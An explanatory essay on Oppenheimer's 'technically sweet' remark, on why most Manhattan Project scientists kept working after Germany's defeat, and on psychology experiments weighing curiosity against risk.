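# Scientific curiosity and "technically sweet" problems as pressures against restraint

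## What does "technically sweet" mean, and what does the phrase claim?

The phrase "technically sweet" comes from the American physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. On 13 April 1954 he testified, "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." He added that people argue about its use only after it has worked. He was speaking at a closed hearing on his security clearance, which the US Atomic Energy Commission had suspended in December 1953 and would revoke after the hearing, according to the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*.

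Writers on science have since treated the remark as an explanation of why able people build dangerous things. If this explanation is right, nobody can count on researchers to hold back from harmful work when it is going best. The philosopher of science Heather Douglas, in *The Bitter Aftertaste of "Technical Sweetness"*, extends the worry to present-day "dual-use" research, which others could turn to harmful ends. She argues that the lure of success in their field makes it hard for such scientists to see the downsides, let alone weigh them.

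*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the transcript edited by Polenberg (2002), shows that Oppenheimer made the remark while explaining why the General Advisory Committee had recommended in 1949 against developing the hydrogen bomb, or "the Super". He chaired the committee, whose scientists advised the Commission. He said he could not well imagine that the committee would have written in the same tone if it had known then what it knew by early 1951. He offered the general rule as his own judgement and supported it with one example, the atomic bomb, which he thought nobody had opposed making. He also expected some colleagues to disagree with him about the 1949 report.

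Oppenheimer said this in testimony, while defending his record. The sociologist Richard Sennett (2008), in *The Craftsman*, mistakes it for a diary note, which makes it sound more like a private confession than it was. The transcript's wording is probably accurate, because Oppenheimer used "sweet" again in the same sense when he testified three days later. The stenographers did make mistakes, though. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full*, repeats a report that they heard "an anomalous rise" where Oppenheimer had said "an omelet rise".

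### What makes a problem sweet

A chessboard puzzle is a harmless example of technical sweetness. Two diagonally opposite corners are cut off the board, and you try to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two neighbouring squares. You can try arrangements for an hour without success before you notice that the colours make it impossible. Every domino covers one black square and one white, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. But diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

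Nobody needs this result, but people work at the puzzle because it is hard without being hopeless, the solution is short and uses only what was in plain view from the start, and anyone who sees it knows at once that it is right. Douglas describes technical sweetness similarly, as all the pieces fitting together beautifully and functionally, with success coming "in a neat package". A weapon can also have these qualities. When the first atomic bomb went off in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, its success was immediately obvious. Douglas writes that Oppenheimer's first words were "It worked!"

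Oppenheimer did not distinguish between elegance and feasibility, though neither guarantees the other. On 16 April he told the board that the hydrogen bomb programme of 1949 had been "a tortured thing" that one could well argue made little technical sense. The 1951 programme, he said, was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". In Polenberg's transcript he also says that his feeling about development changed "when the practicabilities became clear", which refers to whether the bomb could be built, not to its elegance. His testimony therefore leaves open whether physicists gave way to an elegant idea or simply to the news that a hydrogen bomb was possible.

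Curiosity also differs from technical sweetness, though less sharply. Norris Bradbury, who succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, told the same hearing, "A scientist wants to know." Someone who only wants to know can be content with a negative answer, as with the dominoes, while someone captivated by a sweet problem wants the thing to work. The difference is smaller with a bomb, because the surest way to find out whether a design works is to build one and set it off.

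### Three claims in one remark

Oppenheimer packed three claims into his remark, and a reader can accept any of them and reject the others.

One claim the phrase makes is that the appeal of a problem causes people to go ahead. This is interesting only if they would otherwise have held back, or at least hesitated longer. Their enjoyment of the work isn't enough to show that. A physicist may love a problem but work on it only because of the war, and would then have worked on a duller one too.

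It is also unclear how the pull works. Douglas thinks it blinds researchers to dangers that would be obvious to someone less involved. But on 16 April Oppenheimer said that once the design was good, the remaining problem was the military, political and "humane" one of what to do with the weapon, so he saw the moral question and put it off. An outsider who points out the danger could help if Douglas is right, but if researchers are postponing the question, they will agree with the outsider and carry on.

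The claim about timing is that moral argument begins only after technical success. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist at Los Alamos, supported this at the hearing, testifying that he and his colleagues started thinking about the moral implications only when the bomb dropped on Japan. But haste can also delay moral argument, and secrecy can prevent it, even when a problem isn't technically sweet. Douglas notes that when the physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned from Los Alamos in December 1944, he was under orders not to discuss his decision with the other scientists there.

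It is also unclear whether the argument has to come after the work. Richard Sennett's teacher, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, distinguished the worker absorbed in a task, who asks only "How?", from people who stop work and ask one another "Why?" Sennett thinks this division is false, because people think while they make things and talk to each other about what they are making. Arendt herself, as he recalls, believed that the public should have debated the atomic bomb while it was being built, and that this could have been done without revealing the technical secrets. On either view, people argue late because of habit or the way the work is arranged, and they could change that.

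Finally, the phrase can be read as a licence, meaning that it is excusable to go ahead because this is how things go. Oppenheimer never quite said so. "You go ahead and do it" can describe what people do or state a rule, as "you drive on the left" can, and he didn't clarify which he meant. He came closer to a rule on 16 April, when he said that once he had seen how to make the thing, it was clear to him "that one had to at least make" it.

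The licence is weak as an argument. The fact that people generally yield to a temptation does not make yielding right, and if the causal claim is true, it is a reason to give people other than the researchers a say. The licence also depends on there still being something left to decide after the success. Sennett objects that the public then faces "usually irreversible facts on the ground". Oppenheimer's testimony supports this objection. Gordon Gray, who chaired the board, asked whether he drew a sharp distinction between developing a weapon and committing oneself to use it. Oppenheimer replied that there was one, "but in fact we have not made it". He dated his strong moral convictions about the hydrogen bomb to the time when he realised that the United States would tend to use any weapon it had. If he was right about that tendency, building the weapon before debating it had already settled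 part of the debate.

### Restraint, intrinsic motivation and rationalization

Restraint is a researcher's choice not to start or publish work, or to slow or stop it, because of the harm it could do. The definition depends on the reason, so a chemist who stops working on a poison out of boredom or because the funding ran out has not shown restraint.

This makes restraint hard to recognise from outside. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2022), in *Paths Untaken*, uses "restraint" mainly to mean a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a whole technology. He warns that people looking back tend to assume an abandoned technology could never have worked, even when its makers gave it up because of the risk. People also remember existing weapons more readily than unbuilt ones. Testing Oppenheimer's remark only against bombs that were built makes it too easy to confirm.

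The closest psychological term for what a technically sweet problem produces is intrinsic motivation, which means wanting to do a task because it is interesting rather than for pay, status or results. *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, by Ayelet Fishbach and Kaitlin Woolley, reports that scholars broadly agree on this definition and describes it as pursuing an activity "as its own end". An onlooker cannot identify this motive just by watching what someone does. In an example from *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), a review of early experiments on rewards, one person reads a book because it is interesting and another because there is a reward for finishing it.

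Motives also mix and change. *What Motivates Academic Scientists to Engage in Research Commercialization* (Lam 2010) reports interviews with 36 scientists and a survey of 735 at five British research universities about why they took out patents, founded companies or did other commercial work. Lam sorted their motives into "gold" (money), "ribbon" (reputation and career) and "puzzle" (the satisfaction of solving the problem). Most wanted the ribbon, and often used commercial work to fund their research. Far fewer thought personal gain important, and the puzzle mattered to many. The scientists most comfortable in business wanted both the puzzle and the gold. These findings rest on self-reports about work that few would call dangerous, so they cannot show how strong the puzzle motive is against a moral objection. They do show that asking whether curiosity or money drives scientists may be the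 wrong question. Lam also draws on a theory of motivation in which people can adopt the values behind a task they first took up for an outside reason. A physicist could join a project out of fear and stay because the work had become absorbing.

A rationalization is a justification that someone finds after making a choice on other grounds and sincerely believes was the cause, which distinguishes it from a lie. In *Rationalization is rational*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2019) describes a person who acts, then concocts the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and often adopts them. The journal printed 26 commentaries on his article, and their titles show disagreement. One concerns rationalization before the action, one calls the evidence exaggerated, and another holds that rationalization is rare and reasoning pervasive. Rationalization before the action matters for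 research because a scientist may settle on a project in an afternoon, then spend a month assembling good reasons for it before starting.

### The rival explanations

At least six other motives compete with curiosity as explanations, and the hearing contains examples of several. Fear of a rival is the most familiar. John Lansdale, a wartime security officer of the bomb project, testified that he and his colleagues believed the Germans were far ahead and that whichever nation got the bomb first would win the war. Duty to one's country is closely related to fear but can outlast it. Oppenheimer testified that he would have done anything people asked him to do if he thought it technically feasible, which is a different account of his conduct from the one about technical sweetness.

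Lam calls money "gold" and career rewards "ribbon". Loyalty to colleagues can keep people in a role after their reasons for taking it have gone. When Oppenheimer wondered in 1950 whether to give up the chair of the advisory committee, the physicists he consulted mostly told him that they should all stick together and that he should not resign. Others believe in the benefits of the work. Douglas writes that many at Los Alamos in 1945 thought that only the use of the bomb would bring humanity to end war for good. And some researchers do not believe in the danger. Before the discovery of nuclear fission in late 1938, most physicists thought a nuclear weapon utterly impractical, so they saw no need for restraint.

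If these explanations are really different, different events should bring the work to a halt:

| Why the researcher goes ahead | What should make the researcher stop or hesitate |
|---|---|
| Curiosity | The problem turns into routine, or proves ugly |
| Fear of a rival | Good evidence that the rival is not building it |
| Duty to country | The government no longer wants the work |
| Money and career | Better pay or standing elsewhere |
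| Loyalty to colleagues | The group breaks up, or decides to stop |
| Belief in the benefits | The benefits look doubtful, or a safer route to them appears |
| Disbelief in the danger | Convincing evidence of danger |

The strongest evidence for curiosity would be people whose choices change with the problem while other conditions stay the same. They join when the problem becomes elegant, or drift away once only engineering is left, even though the threat has not changed. Evidence against curiosity would be people who work just as willingly on the dull parts, or who leave within weeks of learning that the enemy has no bomb.

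Even the first pattern is hard to interpret, because elegance and feasibility are hard to separate. When a design suddenly becomes good, a rival may also find it, its benefits are closer, and the career prospects of whoever works on it improve. Someone moved only by fear of the Soviet Union could therefore have come to support the hydrogen bomb in 1951 on the same day as someone moved only by the design's beauty. To distinguish the two motives, we would need to see whether physicists were also drawn to a clumsy design that was sure to work. History seldom provides such a case. An experimenter can arrange something similar by varying how interesting a task is while keeping its risks and rewards fixed, but only with stakes far below those of a weapon.

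What researchers say about their own motives is also evidence, though weaker. Fear and duty are respectable motives, so people have reason to name them first, and may believe what they say. Admitting to plain fascination is riskier for the speaker's reputation, so it probably deserves more weight, though not full weight, because "I could not resist" is also an excuse.

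## Why did most atomic bomb scientists keep working once Germany was beaten?

Many of the physicists who built the atomic bomb joined the project because they feared that Hitler would get one first. Late in 1944 American intelligence learned that the German effort had failed, and on 8 May 1945 Germany surrendered. Los Alamos scientists began working six-day weeks soon after the intelligence came in, according to the narrator of the 1981 television documentary *The Day After Trinity*, and they tested a bomb ten weeks after the surrender. Frank Oppenheimer, a physicist on the project and Robert Oppenheimer's younger brother, recalls in the film that when Germany surrendered "nobody slowed up one little bit". If fear of a German bomb was what kept the scientists at work, we would expect some of them to have stopped after the intelligence came in or after the surrender.

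Not everyone at Los Alamos heard the news about Germany in 1944. Robert Wilson, who headed the laboratory's research division, says in the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in April 1982, that he and his colleagues understood at the end of the war how little the Germans had achieved. Fear of a German bomb may therefore explain why people worked through the winter, but it can't explain why they kept working in the ten weeks after the surrender. *In Any Light*, by the historians Galison and Bernstein (1989), finds that virtually no scientist challenged the making of the bomb before Germany's defeat, and that few opposed its use on Japan afterwards.

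### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos from Britain early in 1944, was the exception. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail. Rotblat described his departure in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Nuclear Museum reprints a long extract as *Rotblat Account*.

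Joseph Rotblat had joined for an unusually specific reason. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he thought of the bomb in February 1939 and tried to put it out of his mind, but took the idea up again when Germany overran Poland that September. He reasoned that if Hitler had a bomb, only the threat of retaliation would stop him from using it, so the Allies needed their own to ensure that nobody used one. That reason would no longer apply once there was no German bomb to deter, while a physicist who had joined simply to help win the war had no such clear point at which to reconsider.

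Even so, Rotblat stayed for most of a year after he began to doubt. He saw on arrival how enormous the American effort was, and concluded that Germany could hardly match it during the war. But he couldn't rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then allies. Rotblat felt this as a betrayal. When he learned towards the end of the year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

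When Rotblat tried to leave Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there produced a thick dossier of supposed evidence that he was a Soviet spy. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented. The chief conceded that it was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

### His list of motives

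Rotblat asked other scientists, both before he left the project and long afterwards, why they stayed. The most common answer, he writes, was "pure and simple scientific curiosity", a strong urge to find out whether the calculations and predictions would come true. These scientists thought that they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test in New Mexico. Others were willing to wait until peace came, because they accepted that the bomb could save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Still others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that taking a stand alone would harm their careers.

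Rotblat goes on to say that the scientists who gave these reasons, the ones with a social conscience, were a minority. Most scientists, he says, had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. Writers who cite his list as evidence of the power of curiosity tend to leave this out. He ranks curiosity first only among people who felt they needed a reason to stay, and does not rank the motives of the others. Oppenheimer's remark has to be tested on the people who felt that need, but there may not have been many of them.

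The list is also one man's impression of conversations, and it gives no numbers. Rotblat had been in Britain for more than four months when Germany surrendered, so he did not see how his colleagues took the news. His emphasis changed over the years. In *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Rotblat, 2001), he attributes the project's undiminished pace largely to "inertia" and explains that the scientists, having gone so far, were eager to see the conclusion of their efforts. In the National Security Archive interview, he combines this inertia with curiosity, saying that people who had gone so far wanted to see whether the calculations came out in practice.

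Curiosity about whether the bomb would work, which even a newly arrived physicist could feel, is a different motive from reluctance to waste years already spent on it. Rotblat's colleagues probably felt both, but we can't tell from his accounts how much of each.

### Feynman, Wilson and Dyson

Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos in his twenties and later won a Nobel Prize, discussed his own conduct in BBC Horizon's *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out* (1981). He said he had started because the Germans were a danger. He then acted wrongly, "immorally I would say", by forgetting that reason, so it never occurred to him to reconsider when Germany fell: "I simply didn't think, okay?"

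Feynman said he carried on with the bomb because everybody was working very hard together, and because once you have decided on a project you keep trying to make it succeed. He didn't give curiosity as a reason, even though he said in the same interview that his real prize in physics was the pleasure of finding things out. After Hiroshima he was elated, and sat on a Jeep playing drums while people got drunk. It was only later, in a New York restaurant, that he started working out how much of the city such a bomb would destroy. He became convinced that there was no point in building bridges, because they would soon be destroyed anyway. He allowed that the recent death of his wife might have contributed to this feeling.

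Wilson did think about it at the time, which makes his case harder to explain. He had been a pacifist before the war. Early in 1945 he put up notices for a meeting on the impact of "the gadget", the laboratory's name for the bomb, and Oppenheimer tried to talk him out of holding it. In the *Day After Trinity* interview, about 35 years later, Wilson remembered 30 to 50 people attending. In 1982 he recalled about twenty, meeting in a very cold building some time between January and April.

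The scientists met to discuss why they should go on making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. By Wilson's 1982 account, Oppenheimer dominated the discussion. The argument was that if the bomb was still secret when the founding conference of the United Nations opened in San Francisco on 25 April, the delegates would organise the peace without knowing about it. The army would probably try to keep it secret after the war unless somebody demonstrated it dramatically, and others could build what Americans could build. The scientists agreed that they should finish the bomb and demonstrate it, so that those who made the peace would know what they were dealing with.

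This argument has some merit, but it came with a deadline, and the scientists missed it. Delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, and the first test, which was itself secret, didn't take place until 16 July. If the San Francisco conference justified the work, someone should have reopened the question at the end of June, but Wilson doesn't mention a second meeting. A defender could reply that the exact date mattered less than making the bomb public before the peace was settled. That may be so, but the scientists kept working after the deadline passed, so the argument perhaps had little to do with why they continued. Wilson describes the decision as logical in the film but calls it a rationalization in the Nuclear Museum interview.

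Wilson also regretted staying. He says in the film that he would like to think he would have walked away when Germany fell, and he cannot understand why he didn't, except that leaving "simply was not in the air". He says it was as if someone had programmed them, and "we as automatons were doing it". He knew of nobody who had left. Rotblat had gone a few months earlier, but on orders from security he had given a personal reason for leaving, so the one example that might have prompted Wilson to consider it did not. Wilson felt physically sick when he heard about Hiroshima. After the war he gave up his security clearance and did no more work on bombs.

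The most quoted witness to the lure of the weapons is the physicist Freeman Dyson. In the second part of *The Day after Trinity* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), he speaks of "the glitter of nuclear weapons" and says it is irresistible "if you come to them as a scientist". He knew the temptation at first hand, having worked after the war on Project Orion, a scheme for driving a spaceship with nuclear bombs. But he spent the war at Britain's Bomber Command and got to know the Los Alamos veterans later, as the Nuclear Museum notes in introducing its interview with him, so he can't testify to what anyone at Los Alamos felt in May 1945.

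Dyson also describes something other than pure curiosity, a sense of power. He talks about having the energy of the stars in one's hands, making it do one's bidding and lifting a million tons of rock into the sky. He says this leads to "technical arrogance", which comes over people when they see what they can do with their minds. A single successful test might have satisfied Rotblat's curious colleagues, but not someone in this state.

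All four men spoke 35 years or more after the event, when they knew about Hiroshima and the arms race. Someone who regrets a decision may find it easier to say he didn't think about it than to say he did and chose wrongly. Wilson's memory also slipped on a simpler matter, since he gave two different counts of how many people attended his own meeting.

### Los Alamos and Chicago

The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago offers a rough comparison. Its scientists belonged to the same project and had feared the same enemy. They had started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, then worked out how to make plutonium in reactors and separate it. By 1945 the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, were producing plutonium, and Chicago's heaviest work was over.

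Los Alamos faced a new and very difficult problem in the same months in which the German threat faded. In 1944 physicists found that plutonium often splits spontaneously. The simplest kind of bomb fires one piece of metal into another, but with plutonium it would have blown itself apart before much of the metal could react. The alternative was implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it evenly from every side. Wilson recalls in *A Reluctant Division Leader* that Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory that August and gave one new division the job of developing an implosion bomb.

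The protests came from scientists at Chicago. In June 1945 a committee there under the physicist James Franck asked the government not to use the bomb against civilians and to seek international control of nuclear energy. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the project, then wrote a petition to President Truman. An early version, printed in Szilard, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in that phase of the war, and 59 people at Chicago signed it. Szilard softened it to win more support. The final text, Szilard (1945), *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dated 17 July, asked only that Japan first have a chance to surrender on published terms and that Truman weigh the moral responsibilities. Seventy people signed it, all from Chicago.

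Los Alamos produced nothing similar. This fits the idea that people argue about a weapon when they have time to, since Chicago's physicists were probably no less curious by nature than those in New Mexico. But the two sites differed in several other ways.

Szilard sent the petition to Edward Teller at Los Alamos. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Teller meant to collect signatures there until Oppenheimer talked him out of it. Chicago had Szilard and Franck, while Los Alamos had Oppenheimer, a much-admired director who discouraged such petitions. Not everyone who signed worked closely on weapon design. Judging by the job titles on the list, about twenty signers were physicists, nearly as many were chemists, and about a dozen worked in biology or health.

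Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, fits the theory less well. People there also signed the petition, until the military stopped it. One signer, the chemist Howard Gest, belonged to a group that was busy with work for the bomb. According to the abstract of Gest (2001), *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, the group had to prepare "gigantic amounts" of radioactive barium for the physicists at Los Alamos.

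The Chicago scientists kept working too. The signers wrote that Germany's defeat had averted the danger of an atomic attack on the United States. That danger was why many of them had joined the project, yet they asked for limits on how the government used the bomb and did not conclude that the project should end. We can therefore learn something from the comparison about who spoke up, but little about who would have stopped working.

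### Absorption and curiosity

Recollections from Los Alamos suggest that scientists kept working because they were too absorbed in the work to think about anything else, which is close to curiosity but not the same. Wilson says in the film that in the push towards the test it was very hard "to stop and think". He worked almost every night until he nearly dropped, slept a little and came back, even on weekends. Frank Oppenheimer says that "the machinery had caught us in its trap" and that they were anxious to get the bomb to work.

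People can become absorbed in work that raises no fascinating question, such as wiring or a delivery schedule, and much of the work on the bomb was of that kind. Feynman, in *Los Alamos From Below*, says the work there was "not much science; it was mostly engineering". In the film, Hans Bethe says that wanting to find out the deep secrets of nature is a very different attitude from wanting to produce a mechanism that works, and that Oppenheimer changed completely to suit the new job.

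If the scientists kept working mainly because they were absorbed in the work, rather than because they were curious, the remedy is different too. Nobody can make physicists less curious, but a director can slow the schedule or set aside a day for debate.

Wilson's meeting is the best evidence that lack of time can't fully explain why the scientists kept working. In the middle of the rush, twenty or more of them spent an evening discussing whether they should go on. They made the moral case for stopping, but it didn't prevail, and they went back to the laboratory and worked as hard as before. Lack of time may explain why Feynman, by his own account, never raised the question, but it doesn't explain why Wilson kept working after raising it with a roomful of colleagues.

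It also doesn't explain the scientists who told Rotblat they would debate the bomb after the test. They had noticed the moral question but put it off. For them at least, curiosity in the narrow sense seems the right word, because the test would show whether the calculations were correct.

### Japan, momentum and trust

The most obvious rival explanation is that the United States was still fighting Japan, as it had been since December 1941, before Los Alamos existed. The battle for Okinawa in the spring of 1945 caused about 50,000 American casualties, according to the film. Robert Krohn, a young physicist at the laboratory, points out in the film that the troops about to land in Japan were glad of the bomb. Rotblat, in the National Security Archive interview, says that news of Japanese cruelty to prisoners changed many colleagues' minds about using the bomb. Even the signers of Szilard's petition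 granted that the war had to end quickly and that atomic attacks might be effective.

A scientist who believed the bomb would save American lives did not need an irresistible problem to keep working, and some surely did believe it. But Frank Oppenheimer, who worked on the bomb, says that they all continued after the German surrender and that "it wasn't because we understood the significance against Japan". His account is more reliable about his own motives than about everyone else's. Still, his denial is credible, because saving American lives was the most respectable reason available after Hiroshima and he had nothing to gain by rejecting it.

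Scientists also kept working because they hoped the bomb would help bring peace, and this hope was not limited to Wilson's meeting. Frank Oppenheimer recalls that during the war they all thought such a powerful device could change how nations talked about war. This hope may have been both sincere and convenient, since it allowed people who hated the bomb to keep building it.

Pressure to continue also came from above. Rotblat remarks that Germany's surrender was never going to make Groves close the project. Galison and Bernstein write that the project had by then "taken on a larger momentum", since its scientists were already exploring basic nuclear physics and recommending more powerful weapons for after the war, including the Super. A physicist who resigned would not have stopped any of this, and he could have damaged his career. Gene Dannen, who edited the text of Szilard's petition, found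 government lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often noted when their employment ended. He thinks it reasonable to conclude that officials used the lists for retaliation. Any retaliation came later and doesn't prove that fear for their careers kept scientists quiet in 1945, though such fear would not have been foolish.

Finally, many scientists thought that the decision belonged to somebody else. Teller recalled Oppenheimer telling him that scientists had no business meddling in political pressure of that kind because they knew too little about it. Teller was ashamed of having given in. Oppenheimer sat on the panel of four scientists that advised the government on the bomb's use and reported seeing no acceptable alternative to direct use. This attitude was sometimes resignation rather than trust. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, thought the petition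 was a good idea but felt that the military had long since made up its mind.

The scientists who meant to wait for the test before they argued had only three weeks between the test and the bombing of Hiroshima. Szilard dated his final petition the day after the test. Groves did not send it to the Secretary of War until August, and according to the Nuclear Museum, neither the Secretary nor Truman ever saw it.

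## How strongly does curiosity compete with caution in experiments?

Some of the physicists who stayed at Los Alamos told Joseph Rotblat that they wanted to see whether their calculations were correct. Such recollections can't show how strong that wish was compared with their doubts. Psychologists can test this more directly, though on a much smaller scale, by making people curious about something and attaching a risk to finding out.

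### The pull of a missing answer

Much of this research starts from the information-gap theory that the economist George Loewenstein set out in *The psychology of curiosity* (1994). He describes curiosity as a kind of deprivation that people feel when they notice a gap in their knowledge or understanding. Marvin and Shohamy (2016) describe this as the gap between what someone knows and what they want to know. Ignorance alone is therefore not enough to make people curious. Few people want to know the melting point of an alloy they have never heard of, but a metallurgist who has filled in every other figure in a table may stay late to find it.

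On this theory, curiosity grows as the answer comes near. Suppose a physicist has sixteen possible designs for a device, only one of which works, and each test rules out half of those that remain. The first test leaves eight designs, the second four, the third two and the fourth one. Each test provides one bit of information, but only the fourth identifies the working design. After three tests the physicist lacks only one of the original four bits, but is probably much more curious than at the start.

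Loewenstein wanted to explain why curiosity is intense, passes quickly, goes with impulsive behaviour and tends to disappoint once satisfied. If he is right, researchers will find it hardest to stop in the last weeks before a result, when they also know most about what they are making. A delay might help, because the feeling passes. The work at Los Alamos in the ten weeks between Germany's surrender and the first bomb test fits this explanation, since the laboratory was very close to its answer, but schedule pressure explains it equally well.

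The theory also implies that a curious researcher will lose interest after finding the answer. It therefore fits the curiosity of Rotblat's colleagues better than the sense of power that Freeman Dyson described.

People's curiosity also competes with their wish for comfort. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory by adding that people seek out facts they will like thinking about and avoid facts they won't, and reports five experiments on this with about 2,300 participants. A weapons designer could therefore be eager to learn whether a device works but reluctant to learn how many people it would kill.

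### Pens, noises and insects

Hsee and Ruan (2016), in *The Pandora Effect*, asked whether people would expose themselves to something unpleasant merely to resolve an uncertainty. In the first of their four experiments, 54 students waited for what they took to be the real study. The experimenter showed them some pens, supposedly left over from earlier research, and said they could click them to kill time. Some of the pens gave a 60-volt shock, according to Pacific Standard's *Aren’t You Dying to Know What This Story Is About?*

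Half the students could tell the pens apart because the five live pens had red stickers and the five harmless ones had green. The other half saw ten pens with yellow stickers and knew only that some were live. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, students who could tell the pens apart clicked about one green pen and two red ones on average, while those who couldn't clicked about five yellow ones.

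This result is easy to overstate, because uncertainty raised the number of clicks by about two-thirds but the number of shocks by much less. Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* reports that half the pens were live, so five clicks on yellow pens would bring about two and a half shocks. The students with red and green pens, who knew which were live, gave themselves about two. They also preferred the pens that hurt. Perhaps they wondered what a shock felt like, or perhaps they were bored and a harmless pen did nothing.

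In the second experiment, students had ten pens of each colour in front of them and again clicked more of the uncertain ones. In the third, 53 students sat at a screen with 48 buttons. Buttons labelled "nails" played the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard, those labelled "water" played running water, and those with a question mark were equally likely to play either. Students who saw mostly question marks clicked about 39 buttons, compared with about 28 for those who saw mostly labelled ones. The students who saw mostly question marks also felt worse afterwards, which fits Loewenstein's point about disappointment.

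The fourth experiment is the most relevant to restraint. Participants online could click on obscured pictures to reveal cockroaches, centipedes and other unpleasant-looking insects. As before, uncertainty increased the clicking, but people clicked less if they first had to predict how they would feel about their choice. Even brief foresight apparently weakened their curiosity. But Robert Wilson's meeting at Los Alamos did not stop the work there, so foresight may not be enough to restrain people who have worked on a project for years.

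All four experiments came from the same two researchers, but a later study by another team partly supports their explanation. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (2022), participants who were supposed to be entertaining themselves with their thoughts could also give themselves four types of electric shock, one of unpredictable strength. Many said afterwards that they had shocked themselves out of curiosity, and fewer people did so in a second study, where they could try each strength beforehand. But participants showed no clear preference for the unpredictable shock, although we would expect one if they mainly wanted to resolve an uncertainty. Most tried all four types, which looks more like general exploration.

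### Gambling for the secret of a magic trick

Students in the pen experiments had little else to do, but participants in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger* (Lau, Ozono and colleagues, 2020) faced a clearer choice between an answer and their own comfort. They watched a short film of a magic trick and rated from 1 to 7 how curious they were to see the solution. They then saw a wheel of fortune showing their risk of losing, which ranged from one in six to five in six. They could refuse the gamble. If they accepted and won, they received a token that might let them see the solution after the session. If they lost, they received one that might lengthen an electric shock at the end.

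In other rounds the prize was food, which participants saw in a photograph and rated in the same way. They had not eaten for at least two hours, so the researchers could compare curiosity with hunger.

People accepted more gambles when they wanted the prize more, and fewer when the wheel showed a greater risk of a shock. The researchers measured both effects as changes in the odds of accepting, meaning the chance of accepting divided by the chance of refusing. These are the results for tricks, trivia questions and food together:

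| Experiment | People analysed | Odds of gambling, per unit of desire | Odds of gambling, per unit of shock risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32 | multiplied by 2.1 | multiplied by 0.46 |
| Follow-up | 29 | multiplied by 3.9 | multiplied by 0.25 |
| Brain scans | 61 | multiplied by 2.1 | multiplied by 0.34 |

In the first experiment, someone who would otherwise accept half the gambles would accept about 68 per cent after a one-unit rise in desire, and about 31 per cent after a one-unit rise in risk. The units come from the statistical model and differ between the columns, so we can't tell from the table which force is stronger. Taken separately, curiosity and hunger had almost the same effect in the first experiment, multiplying the odds of accepting a gamble by 3.2 and 3.1. In the scanner, food had a stronger effect than curiosity, possibly because the long preparations had made people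 hungrier.

It took a greater risk to put off people who were very curious about a trick, but there was no sign that they responded less to the wheel than people who were barely curious. If researchers behave in the same way, evidence of danger can still deter the most fascinated of them, though it may have to be stronger.

The follow-up experiment also offers evidence on whether curiosity hides a risk from people or makes them willing to take it. Heather Douglas thinks that technical sweetness blinds researchers to dangers, while Oppenheimer said he had seen the moral question and put it off. Lau and colleagues asked 29 people to estimate their chance of winning before they decided. Curiosity about a trick made no detectable difference to the estimate, and the data favoured a model without any such effect by about 175 to 1. These people saw the risk accurately and took it anyway, which is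 closer to Oppenheimer's account. But they were shown the risk as slices of a wheel. The dangers of a new weapon can't be shown that precisely, which leaves much more room for wishful estimates.

In the third experiment, the researchers scanned participants' brains and showed about half of them trivia questions instead of magic tricks. The ventral striatum, which responds to rewards, was more active when people saw a trick, question or food that they then chose to gamble for. Activity spread to the dorsal striatum when they made the decision. The pattern was much the same for curiosity and food.

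Lau and his colleagues take this as support for a different theory from Loewenstein's. They see little direct evidence that curiosity is an unpleasant lack, and compare it to the "wanting" a hungry person experiences on entering a restaurant. They concede that they did not measure how curiosity felt, so they cannot refute Loewenstein's view. The striatum also does more than process rewards. If they are right, though, surroundings affect how strongly curiosity pulls, and a physicist might find it easier to give up a half-finished device after leaving the laboratory than while standing next to it.

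Holding back may not end the curiosity either. In *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026) studied people's wish to know what would have happened if they had chosen differently, which they act on even though the answer can bring regret. The researchers scanned people playing a balloon game involving risk and analysed data from 38 of them, according to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists identify brain regions that drive curiosity for what might have been*. A scientist who abandons a project for moral reasons may have the same wish for much longer than a player in a scanner, and may learn the answer from a rival who finishes the work.

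### From a mild shock to a weapon

Hsee has suggested that these findings may apply to his own profession. In Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us*, he asks whether people learn to manipulate the human genome and develop new weapons of mass destruction partly out of curiosity, "without sufficient attention to potential risks". The question is reasonable, but the experiments don't come close to answering it.

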